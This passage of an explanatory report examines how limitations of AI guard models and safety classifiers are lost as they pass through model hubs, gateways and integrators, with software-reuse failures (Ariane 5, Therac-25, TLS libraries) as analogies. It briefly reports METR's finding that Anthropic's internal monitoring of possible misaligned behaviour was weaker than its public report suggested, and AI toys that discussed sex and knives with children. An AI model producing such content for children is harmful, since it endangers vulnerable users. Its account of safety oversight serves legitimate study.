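| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Software filled in a limitations field | 16.74% |

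These shares range from a sixth to three-quarters, mostly because the studies counted different things in different groups of models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), an analysis of 100 Hugging Face cards, probably comes closest to explaining the range. More than 90% of those cards covered the model's architecture, its test scores and the computing power it needs. Many also mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth. A study that counts any mention of limitations will therefore report a much higher share than one that counts only detailed descriptions.

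### Licences and languages

Licences are easier to trace than warnings, because each model has a single licence tag. Laufer and colleagues compared the tags in 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence differed in 14.98% of them. They could arrange the 20 most common licences in an order, running broadly from restrictive to permissive, that 84% of the changes followed.

Google's Gemma licence is relatively restrictive. It requires anyone who distributes a Gemma model, or a model derived from one, to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids uses such as sexually explicit chatbots. When a model derived directly from a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has these terms. Gemma's restrictions may still apply legally, but a developer who checks only the derived model's licence tag will not see them.

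Licence drift therefore hides real restrictions, and it affects many of the models that have them. In Chae and colleagues' sample, 17.8% of models had a custom licence that included an acceptable use policy, so replacing the licence on a child model also removes the policy. Even an accurate licence tag can be incomplete. For example, DeepSeek's distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate its large one, come under both the MIT licence and the licence of whichever model they started from. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that earlier research also found licences drifting as models moved between hubs.

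This is the best evidence that statements made upstream get lost downstream, but it concerns rules about what people may do, such as "You may not build a sexual chatbot", rather than information about when a component works, such as "we tested this only in English". Developers also have a motive to drop the rules, since a permissive licence makes their model more attractive. Dropping the information about English gains them little more than a shorter page. 85% of the pairs kept the same licence, although copying a tag is about the easiest thing a developer can do.

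Language tags changed too. Base models tend to list many languages, while their fine-tunes list one or a few, usually including English. The shorter list may add information about a model's limits. If the rail company's software firm retrained a guard model on English messages alone, "English" would be the accurate tag, and it would give the next integrator a stricter warning than the original list of eight languages. But a developer in a hurry might tick "English" without testing anything. Laufer and colleagues studied the tags, and nobody has checked how the models in those pairs perform in the languages dropped from them.

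### Does a shorter card mean lost limits?

Although many parent cards state some limits and the child's card is half as long, these results don't show that half the limits disappear. For example, a parent's card of 10,000 characters might have 1,000 on limits, 3,000 on installation and 6,000 on test scores. A developer could cut it to 5,000 and keep every limit by dropping all the installation notes and a third of the test scores. They could also reach 5,000 by deleting the limits first.

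Some of the evidence does support the more pessimistic reading. Software that generates a card automatically can record the developer's training settings, but it is unlikely to record that the parent model fails on Polish unless someone enters that information. People also tend to leave out limitations when they write a new description instead of pasting the old card, as happened with Llama Guard, and a fine-tuned model's card is usually a new description.

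A link to the parent model's card might preserve the stated limits, and a two-line card with a good link could be better than a long card without one. But links are often unhelpful. Of the 132 documents in the 2022 study, 45 pointed to an academic paper without summarising its main points, so an integrator has to find the limits in a text written for researchers.

Some stated limitations should be dropped, and card length can't capture this. If a developer retrains a guard on Polish messages and tests it properly, the old warning about Polish is out of date, and copying it would mislead people. Error rates can also go out of date. Meta's figures, for example, no longer applied to the retrained Llama Guard.

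Finally, none of these studies reports safety components separately, though the data certainly include them. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, the most-downloaded model on Hugging Face was Falconsai's detector of explicit images. Some filters also remove such models. Wu and colleagues excluded repositories smaller than 300 MiB, which would leave out a classifier with 50 million parameters stored at four bytes each (about 190 MiB).

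Safety components may be documented better or worse than average. Their makers think about failure for a living, which ought to make them more forthcoming about limits, but François and colleagues pointed out that the makers of classifiers for child abuse images published almost no cards until November 2026. The counts make it likely that a developer who picks up a reused model will find less documentation than came with the original. Some limits have probably gone missing along the way, though the counts don't show how many.

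### A study that would settle it

The missing study would not be especially hard to run. Researchers would collect every guard model and safety classifier on Hugging Face and their descendants. They could identify most parent-descendant pairs from declared parents and infer others from the models' weights. Horwitz and colleagues showed that a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's, and that the number of extreme weight values falls during fine-tuning, so researchers can tell which model came first.

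For each pair, the researchers would use the hub's saved versions to list the limits that the parent's card stated on the day the child was uploaded. Two people would then read the child's card separately and record whether it repeats each limit, links to it, replaces it with a new test result or omits it. The researchers should keep the questions simple, because when Bhat and colleagues asked people to judge how well a card described something, the readers disagreed so much that the team switched to yes/no questions.

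The researchers would also need to record how many of the installation notes and test scores in the same cards survived. If 70% of those survived but only 30% of the limits did, developers would be dropping limits selectively. If about 50% of each survived, limits would be getting lost only because the cards got shorter, and the remedy might be different.

Quantised copies and fine-tunes need separate treatment. Nearly all of a model's limits still apply after compression, so a limit missing from a quantised copy's documentation is a loss. (Compression can also make a model slightly worse, as it did with Llama Guard 3, and so add limits.) Fine-tuning can remove a limit, so the researchers would have to test the fine-tuned model, for instance by running it on harmful messages in Polish, to find out whether the old limit still holds. This testing would take the most work.

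The number of families matters more than the number of pairs. Laufer and colleagues found that siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, at least in their tags, so ten children of Llama Guard provide much less information than ten children of ten different guards. With *m* children per family and a correlation ρ between siblings, *n* pairs are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

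independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the researchers have 400 pairs. If these come from 200 families with two children each, they are worth about 333 independent pairs, and an estimate that half the limits survive would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If they come from ten families with 40 children each, they are worth about 45, and the margin grows to about 15 points. There may not be 200 families of guard models on the hub, in which case the researchers would have to accept a rougher answer.

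Even this study would cover only Hugging Face. To find out what documentation reaches an integrator, someone would have to follow it from the model cards through the catalogues, gateways and product pages, as the Llama Guard trace did for one model family.

### Limits that never reach the public

Every study of cards starts from what the supplier published, so it misses any limits the supplier knew about but left out. If a supplier knows of ten limits and publishes six, and a reseller repeats three, comparing the two public pages will show that half the limits survived, even though the integrator received only three of the ten.

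Suppliers withhold some information, for commercial and other reasons. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a qualitative study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. Outsiders can rarely tell what is missing because they would need to see the unpublished material.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had such access. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger that the company's Claude models might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic also uses monitors to watch how the models behave inside the company, and an appendix to the public version of the report states the monitors' limits in a section headed "Important limitations". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, after reading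 the internal version. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is a judgement by three informed readers, and nobody can check it without the withheld examples. They described their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. The case differs from that of a resold guard model because Anthropic both builds and runs these monitors, so there is no integrator to mislead. The people affected are those outside the company who rely on the public report to judge how safe it is.

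A similar gap had appeared in March 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and saw five passages missing from the public version.

A supplier with good reasons to withhold details can still disclose that something is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the speed of AI research, not safety components, but it gives an example. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

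## Do builders read the limits, and why do they drop them?

A limit that reaches the integrator protects people only if someone reads it and changes something in response. Researchers have hardly studied this step. Nobody seems to have watched developers choose a guard model and noted whether they scroll down to the limitations. The closest evidence comes from asking developers what they do. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on other people's models, surveyed 86 more, and sorted 874 reported AI incidents by what had gone wrong.

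### What developers say they do

The interviews took about an hour each and followed a project from choosing a model to maintaining the finished product. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, but only 13 turned up. They then added five people from their own network and dropped two whose answers were not useful.

Five of the 16 builders described studying information about a model, such as research papers and benchmark results, before using it. Eight said they relied on model developers to follow good safety practice, often because they trusted the developers' reputations.

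One developer could have given both answers, so the two groups may overlap. The interviews were also open-ended, so a developer who reads every model card but didn't think to mention it counts among the other eleven. The sample was small and not random. Even in a random sample, five out of 16 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 56%. Gao and colleagues' conclusion that developers do too little when they select a model is plausible, but the interviews can't establish how common the problem is.

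The survey doesn't help much here, because it left out reading about the model and relying on its maker. It covered eight practices that more than half of the interviewees had raised. Documentation was one of them, and it averaged 2.93 on a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 (a critical priority). Only collecting user feedback scored lower. The question was about writing documentation, so the score doesn't show whether builders read it. The result is still bad for the next company in the chain, because if the rail company's software firm is typical, it will write down less about its chatbot than the rail company needs.

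The same survey offers weak evidence that some developers look for limits and fail to find them. Respondents rated 11 possible challenges from 1 to 5, and poor documentation of models and datasets tied with staff shortages for the highest average, 4.26. One interviewee complained that published benchmarks often don't match the developer's task. This fits the counts of model cards, which found a lot of information about architecture and very little about failure. Still, it is easy for a respondent to agree that documentation is poor, and every challenge on the list averaged at least 3.7.

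The incidents came from a public database of AI failures. About half involved an unreliable model, and 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying too heavily on a system's output. About 15% involved both. Developers in the survey had rated unintended use as the least important of eight concerns, although it still scored 4.21 out of 5. Incident reports can show that someone used a system for the wrong job, but seldom whether anyone had told them not to. The interviewees also hadn't built the systems in the database, so the incidents can't confirm or refute what they said about their own work.

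### Does anyone treat one layer as enough?

Seven of the 16 interviewees filtered their models' inputs or outputs, and one of them ran Llama Guard on the replies. This doesn't show whether that developer knew which eight languages the guard supports, or what would have caught a reply that the guard missed. Seven interviewees monitored inputs and outputs after launch, but the totals don't show how many of them also used filters.

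Interviews like these can show that a developer knows about a safeguard and thinks it matters. They are a poor way to find out whether a developer treats one safeguard as sufficient, because few people ever decide that. They install a filter, see that the demo works, and put off adding a second layer. If asked whether one filter is enough, nearly all of them would probably say no. People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so more developers may rely on suppliers than the eight who admitted it.

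An inventory of the safeguards running in real products would provide better evidence. A researcher could ask each team what stops a harmful message that the filter misses, then check the answer against the code.

### Whose job is it to check?

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for a 2023 study of responsibility in AI supply chains. The interviews covered the questions that ethics guidelines tell engineers to ask. The engineers often did not see those questions as theirs to answer. They lacked the power or skill to act, or thought the work belonged to the person before or after them in the chain. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modular software, which lets engineers build one piece without knowing much about the others.

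Each engineer's reasoning is sound enough on its own, because the lab has had no contact with the rail company's passengers and the software firm never saw the guard's training. But both engineers can be right and the Polish messages still go unchecked.

Gao and colleagues found the same habit. One of their interviewees described disclaimers as a way of avoiding responsibility when safety fails. Such a disclaimer looks just like a stated limitation, and a developer who has read a few dozen will learn to skip the whole section. Another interviewee, also a developer, had a better arrangement for customer data. They took each question to the legal or compliance team and stopped work if the answer was no, so it was clear who had to check.

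Adding checkers can even make it more likely that no one checks a component. Suppose a firm checks 80% of the time when it knows it is the only checker, but only 30% of the time when it believes two others are checking. A single firm then leaves the component unchecked 20% of the time, while three firms all skip it 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, of the time. These figures are invented, but the effect occurs whenever firms cut back enough on checking because they think others are doing it.

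### The teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on its tests of AI toys. The worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the bear gave details of how to find and light matches and discussed sex at length when researchers prompted it. AFP adds that the researchers had brought up "kink" themselves, but that the bear then asked about the user's sexual preferences. Some conversations lasted up to an hour.

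OpenAI had published a limit on use by children. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* quotes the company's statement that ChatGPT "is not meant for children under 13" and may produce output that doesn't suit all ages. But that statement is about ChatGPT, OpenAI's own app. A toymaker uses the underlying model through the developer interface, so the model can end up in a toy bear without the warning.

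In Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said its usage policies bind every developer and prohibit using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. These policies govern conduct, but a toymaker needs to know how well the model's own refusals will hold up after an hour with a small child, and it can't learn that from the policies.

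FoloToy did not respond to The New York Times or AFP, so we can only infer that it relied on GPT-4o's built-in safeguards. It may have added filters that failed. GPT-4o's refusals are also part of a general-purpose model, not a separate safety component. Still, FoloToy was in the same position as any integrator, because its product was for one group of users and GPT-4o's maker had warned that the safeguards were for another.

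OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days, and FoloToy withdrew its toys for what it called a company-wide safety audit. Before the end of the month, Futurism found that sales had restarted and that customers could choose GPT-5.1 to power the same bear, Kumma. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, Kumma ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, though the two reports may describe different weeks.

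PIRG then tested the AI companies by having its staff sign up as developers. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", and only Anthropic asked what the product was for. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG could still build a make-believe teddy bear on Anthropic's platform, as well as on Google's and OpenAI's. Asking about a product's purpose evidently does little unless the company acts on the answer.

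The problem persisted a year later. PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes two, a panda and a bunny, that gave sexually explicit answers. The panda also listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a short test before launch could have missed the problem. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, counted at least 28 AI toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. Parents, at the end of this chain, know the least. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* (2026) describes a letter criticizing toymakers and AI companies for telling buyers little about how the toys work.

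### How a limit wears away

James March and Herbert Simon described the general process in *Organizations* (1958) and called it uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next person can't see how weak the evidence was and has to either trust the conclusion or redo the work. March and Simon did not consider this a fault, since an organisation would never get anything done if everybody read all the evidence. In an AI supply chain, though, the evidence stays in a different company, so the reader can't just ask a colleague about it.

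The guard model for the rail company's chatbot might give a message a harm score of 0.68. The threshold is 0.7, so the gateway drops the score and passes on only the word "safe", as it would for a message that scored 0.02. The software firm might have wanted a person to look at the first message, but it can't tell the two apart.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of where this can lead. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The software looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights and sends them to an outside service to decide whether this is a mental health crisis. The service returns "yes", which triggers a crisis plan. A language model writes a therapeutic reply to match the plan, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. Nothing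 has to malfunction for this to happen. If the service had returned "55% likely" instead of "yes", the next piece of software could have asked a follow-up question.

Test results lose their detail in a similar way. Meta's miss rates for Llama Guard, which differ by language, don't fit in a product description, and OpenRouter's page has the phrase "robust safety classification" instead. A salesperson at the software firm might then tell the rail company that a leading guard model protects its chatbot. It's hard to find a false statement at any step, but the claim that reaches the rail company would be too vague for any test to contradict.

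Each writer works from the previous summary. The rail company's purchasing officer reads the software firm's brochure, and whoever wrote it had read the gateway's page but not the model card. The officer can't tell that a caveat is missing, because a brochure that doesn't mention languages looks the same whether the guard handles forty of them or one.

The model can later change without any visible sign, because the software firm's code still calls the same address and gets back the same labels. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) points out that an upstream update can break a product or change its behaviour, and that the downstream firm may be unable to reverse the effect. Kumma's model changed at least once while the bear itself stayed the same. *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (Pendley, 2026) warns shoppers that a bear they buy in November may have changed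 by February. The new model may well be better, but any limits the toymaker had carefully written down would describe the old one.

By now everyone has a reason to think somebody else has checked. The gateway's operator assumes the lab tested its guard, the software firm assumes the operator wouldn't list a bad one, and the rail company assumes the software firm is competent. This is probably the most damaging step. The model card is still online, so anyone with doubts could recover everything the other steps dropped, but people who think the checking is done don't have those doubts.

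### When a safety rule covers only the last firm

Firms can also deliberately leave safety to each other because doing so is profitable. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model this using game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in July 2026. Their main result is that a weak safety rule for downstream firms alone can make the product less safe than no rule at all.

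The model has a regulator and two firms. The generalist makes a general-purpose AI model, and the specialist adapts it for a particular market. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for either firm or both.
2. The firms bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the technology up to some safety level, *g*.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level, *f*.

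Either firm can walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to final safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With the constants set to 1 and a share *s* of the revenue going to the generalist, the profits are

generalist: *s* × *f* − *g*²

specialist: (1 − *s*) × *f* − (*f* − *g*)²

If the firms split the revenue evenly and there is no rule, each does best by adding 0.25. The product then reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875. The generalist can't gain by adding less. If it added nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the generalist's profit would drop to 0.125.

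Now the regulator requires only the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. The generalist can add nothing and let the specialist supply all of it. The specialist's profit shrinks to 0.0049, which is still more than the nothing it would earn by leaving, while the generalist's profit rises to 0.245. The specialist has nearly doubled its effort, but the generalist has withdrawn slightly more than the specialist added, so the product ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.50.

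A drop of 0.01 is small, but a lower floor can cause a larger one. With the same even split, a floor of 0.38 still gives the generalist reason to contribute nothing, and the product falls from 0.50 to 0.38. Below 0.375, the generalist contributes again and the rule has no effect. Laufer and colleagues also let the firms renegotiate the split once they know the rule. In their example with a floor of 0.49, the generalist ends up with about 88% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit.

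They prove that in this version of the game, for any split that gives both firms a share, some floor below the unregulated level will backfire. A floor at or above that level can't backfire, since the specialist has to meet it. Rules for both firms can do much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. Both firms would have preferred this outcome even without regulation, but neither could trust the other to stick to it. The same two effects appeared in simulations where the firms also invested in performance.

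Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law. It also makes strong assumptions: safety is a single quantity, buyers pay more for it, the regulator enforces the rule strictly, and the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist left out. The last assumption fits guard models badly. The rail company's software firm can add a second filter, but it can't easily train someone else's guard model to handle Polish, so a supplier that neglects safety could do more damage than the model suggests. On the other hand, the model leaves out that a supplier with thousands of customers has a reputation to protect.

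Both firms in the game also know exactly how safe the technology is when it changes hands, so no stated limitation can get lost. Suppose instead that a lost caveat leaves the specialist believing the generalist has reached 0.5 when the true level is 0.35. The specialist has to reach 1, so it adds 0.5, stops at 0.85 and thinks it has complied.

### What longer chains do to information

Hopkins and colleagues studied how information gets worse as it passes through more firms. Their example is a hiring tool that has to explain its decisions. The seller built only the last part of the tool, which runs after other firms' models have processed the applicant's CV and references. The seller can't inspect those models, so it has to combine its own explanation with its suppliers' explanations.

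The explanations here are lists of numbers that estimate how much the result would change if each input changed slightly. To combine them, the company multiplies its own numbers by its suppliers', following the chain rule from calculus. Every firm's estimates contain some error, which the multiplication carries into the combined explanation. Hopkins and colleagues prove that in a chain of *d* firms, the expected squared error can grow as fast as *C*^(*d* − 1), plus a term that also increases with the chain's length. The constant *C* depends on how noisy the estimates are and how much the models' outputs change when their inputs change. The growth is exponential only if *C* is greater than 1.

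The researchers also ran a simulation with small neural networks they had trained on artificial data. Each network took in the original data and the outputs of the networks above it, and the researchers varied the number of levels and the number of suppliers per network. In 50 trials of 100 cases each, they compared the passed-along explanation with one from somebody who could query the whole system directly. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain got longer or wider. Rejected applicants who followed the passed-along explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision.

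This applies only partly to stated limitations. A sentence such as "tested only in English" doesn't accumulate noise, because the tenth firm in a chain can copy it as accurately as the second, but any firm can still leave it out. If each firm has an 80% chance of passing it on, it survives four firms about 41% of the time. An integrator who wants the original limitation only has to find one web page, whereas the hiring company would need hundreds or thousands of queries to explain a supplier's model for itself. Error rates and confidence scores are closer to what Hopkins and colleagues simulated, especially when each firm adjusts them before passing them on.

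Neumann and Singh think safety evaluations should examine the whole chain. They argue that most evaluations now test either a model alone or the finished application without examining its parts. Testing the model alone misses what happens when a retrieval system, a safety filter and a user's saved preferences all act on the same message, since one component can amplify or cancel the effect of another. Testing the finished application reveals the combined effect but not its cause, so nobody knows which firm should fix the problem. Publishing a model's weights solves only part of this, because the software around the model may remain hidden.

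Neumann and Singh argue for evaluating the whole chain in addition to testing individual models, but they do not report an experiment. Their goal seems right, though it would be difficult to achieve in practice. A product with five components, each available in three versions, has 243 combinations to test. If each component comes from a different company, all five would have to agree to give an auditor access. An AI agent that picks its tools while it runs may never use the same chain twice.

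### Can a builder skip the card and test instead?

An integrator can test its own product without anyone's permission. If the software firm runs a few hundred harmful messages through its chatbot, it learns how the guard performs with its own passengers, threshold and gateway, which it can't learn from Meta's card. The published miss rates for Llama Guard 3 disagree so widely that a developer can sensibly ignore them all and run a good local test instead.

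Fourteen of the 16 developers Gao and colleagues interviewed described testing or evaluating the safety of their models, more than described any other practice. In the survey, testing averaged 3.07 out of 4. About five in six respondents said they regularly tested for concerns about a model's behaviour or treated such testing as a priority. These answers are about AI models in general, and a developer can test a chatbot thoroughly without measuring what its filter misses.

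The tests varied widely. One interviewee's team scored its outputs automatically and sent the low-scoring ones to human reviewers. Another rewrote question sets that assumed American culture to suit a different culture. A third picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe.

Randomly sampling traffic is a particularly bad way to test a guard. If 0.1% of the rail chatbot's traffic is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no harmful messages. If the firm instead writes 20 harmful messages and the guard catches them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. And if 5% of the harmful messages passengers send are in Polish, a set of 20 that reflects what they send has a 36% chance of including no Polish.

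A developer who had read the card would have known to write some of the test examples in Polish. The local test can replace the supplier's performance figures, but it is a slow and unreliable way to discover a language gap or a required template that the supplier has already documented. Reading the card takes a few minutes and helps the developer decide what to test. The firm also has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, and it may not hear about the change.

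## What does software reuse show about warnings attached to components?

Long before guard models existed, engineers were reusing software in systems it wasn't designed for. Some of the resulting failures were serious enough that investigators worked out exactly which assumption had been lost. Nobody has yet done this for a guard model.

### Ariane 5 and the limit nobody wrote down

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and blew up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked on the older Ariane 4.

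The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Part of it aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart a countdown stopped at the last moment without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

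During those 40 seconds, the software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 4 never gained enough horizontal speed in that time to reach the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number went over the limit and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then received diagnostic data, treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

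The reused code was therefore safe only if the rocket flew like an Ariane 4. The engineers had identified seven variables whose values could become too large, but they protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was wrong for horizontal speed.

The board found no reference to this reasoning in the source code. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to it, but the project had so much documentation that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The unit's specification didn't state the restrictions that came with the design. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so a reader of the specification would have found neither the limit nor the trajectory data showing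 that Ariane 5 would exceed it. The rail company's chatbot has the same problem when only the lab knows that its guard is English-only and only the rail company knows that its passengers also use other languages.

There was no warning to ignore in this case. When the engineers left the variable unprotected, nobody had fully worked out what values it could take after lift-off. The board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation", and thought one would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. That seems likely, but only if the declaration gave the actual number, because engineers who believed they had a large margin might well have written only that the margin was large.

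A test could also have caught the problem. The board was confident that the supplier would have exposed the failure by feeding the unit simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations but dropped them in 1992, partly because it regarded them as fully qualified on their own. The engineers had tested the unit rigorously, in environmental conditions beyond those they expected on Ariane 5, but never on Ariane 5's flight path. Their specification left out that flight path too, and any integrator who hopes to test a component instead of reading its card risks a similar gap.

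### A bug that only blew fuses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six people. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had reused software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. In *Medical Devices*, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson explains that the computer in those machines only added convenience, and the hardware could work without it. The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent a dangerous beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

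In March 1986, a radiation therapy operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time, leaving the beam set for one treatment and the equipment in front of it set for the other. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later.

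*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how physicist Frank Borger found the same bug in a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago. The university used the machine for teaching, and each new class of students seemed to blow its fuses, sometimes three times a week, before the problem disappeared for months. After the Tyler accidents, Borger experimented and found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription were triggering the bug. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so people had noticed only the blown fuses.

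The Therac-20's good record therefore depended on the software and the circuits together, and AECL reused the software without all of the circuits. An integrator could easily do the same with a guard model. Suppose the rail company's software firm runs its guard alongside a language model that refuses nearly every harmful request. No harmful answers get through for a year, so the guard appears to work well. The firm then switches to a cheaper model that refuses fewer harmful requests, and keeps the guard because of its record. Llama Guard 3 caught about five of 105 harmful requests that a model had already answered, which suggests that the firm's guard could miss most of the harmful requests the new model answers.

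AECL had given its customers no reason to worry about the software. Its 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software faults, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure. An operator testified that her instructors had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. During the Tyler overdose, the machine stopped and displayed "MALFUNCTION 54", but the manuals didn't explain the message, and operators were used to restarting the machine after harmless faults. At another clinic, the machine reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

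In April 1986, AECL finally sent customers a warning letter, which told them to stop using the cursor-up key, remove its cap and disable the switch with electrical tape. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the hazard, and because its tone implied that disabling the key was hardly worth the inconvenience, so AECL had to notify customers again.

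IBM's warning against changing Granite Guardian's template has a little of the same weakness, because a developer can't tell from it whether a change would make the guard slightly worse or stop it working. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that nobody accidentally undoes them later, and their advice also applies to the reasons for conditions of use.

In 1987, AECL announced a hardware circuit that would shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. Leveson and Turner point out that this circuit protected patients against a wide range of faults, including undiscovered software errors. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that still exist.

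Ariane and Therac-25 are famous because they failed, and reused software that works doesn't lead to an inquiry. The two cases show how an assumption can get lost, but not how often this happens. Studies of security software are better evidence of frequency.

### Developers and the bright pink box

When an app makes an encrypted connection to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate. The app has to check that an authority it trusts signed the certificate, and that the name on it is the bank's. If the app skips the name check, a criminal with a valid certificate for some other website can pose as the bank and read everything the customer sends. Most developers rely on a library for these checks, but many libraries do only part of the checking and expect the developer to do the rest.

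Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), set up a fake server and offered programs bad certificates, including a genuine one issued to a different website. Chase's banking app for Android accepted a bad certificate. So did software from Amazon and PayPal that online shops used to send customers' payment details. The underlying security libraries were mostly correct, but the developers had misunderstood what the libraries did and what they left to others.

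The libraries' documentation did state these limits, with varying prominence:

- **Java.** One of Java's interfaces skipped the name check unless the developer added it. The interface's own documentation didn't explain this, and the warning was deep inside a separate reference guide. Many programs never made the check.
- **Python.** Several standard modules didn't check certificates at all. A bright pink box on the front page of the documentation for one of them warned about this and ended "Use at your own risk!" Georgiev and colleagues found that even high-security applications routinely used these modules.
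- **cURL.** This library checked names by default. The setting for the check had to be 2, while a similar-looking setting next to it took true or false. Amazon's developers set both to "true", which the software converted to 1, and that turned the name check off. PayPal had disabled both checks in an earlier version, and in April 2012 it "fixed" this by making Amazon's mistake.

The Python case suggests that moving limitations to the top of the model card may not solve the problem, since developers used the modules despite a pink warning box on the front page. But the study could only find developers who used the modules anyway, and some others may have read the box and chosen something else. The alternatives weren't easy either, because even Python's dedicated security module left the name check to the developer. A warning probably works better when it offers a simple alternative. Microsoft's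 advice to add "additional validation layers" to Prompt Shields is more like the pink box, because it doesn't name any.

The cURL mistake is different, because more warnings might not have helped much. The manual already told developers to keep the value at 2. Amazon's developers were trying to turn the protection on, and anyone reviewing their code would have seen "true" next to a security setting. Georgiev and colleagues called the interface "almost perversely bad" and recommended that libraries let developers ask for a secure connection without setting each check themselves.

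Python eventually stopped relying on the warning box in its documentation. *PEP 476* (Gaynor, 2014) proposed that Python's web modules check certificates by default, and they did so from versions 2.7.9 and 3.4.3. The change protected developers who had never read the documentation, as long as they upgraded. However, *PEP 493* describes the problems it caused for administrators of private networks, who often used certificates that no outside authority had signed.

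Gaynor had limited the change to web connections to avoid breaking too much at once. Ten years later, Gaynor was still explaining to a security mailing list that this "was never intended to be the final destination" (*Python standard library defaults to insecure TLS for mail protocols*, 2024).

### How common is misuse?

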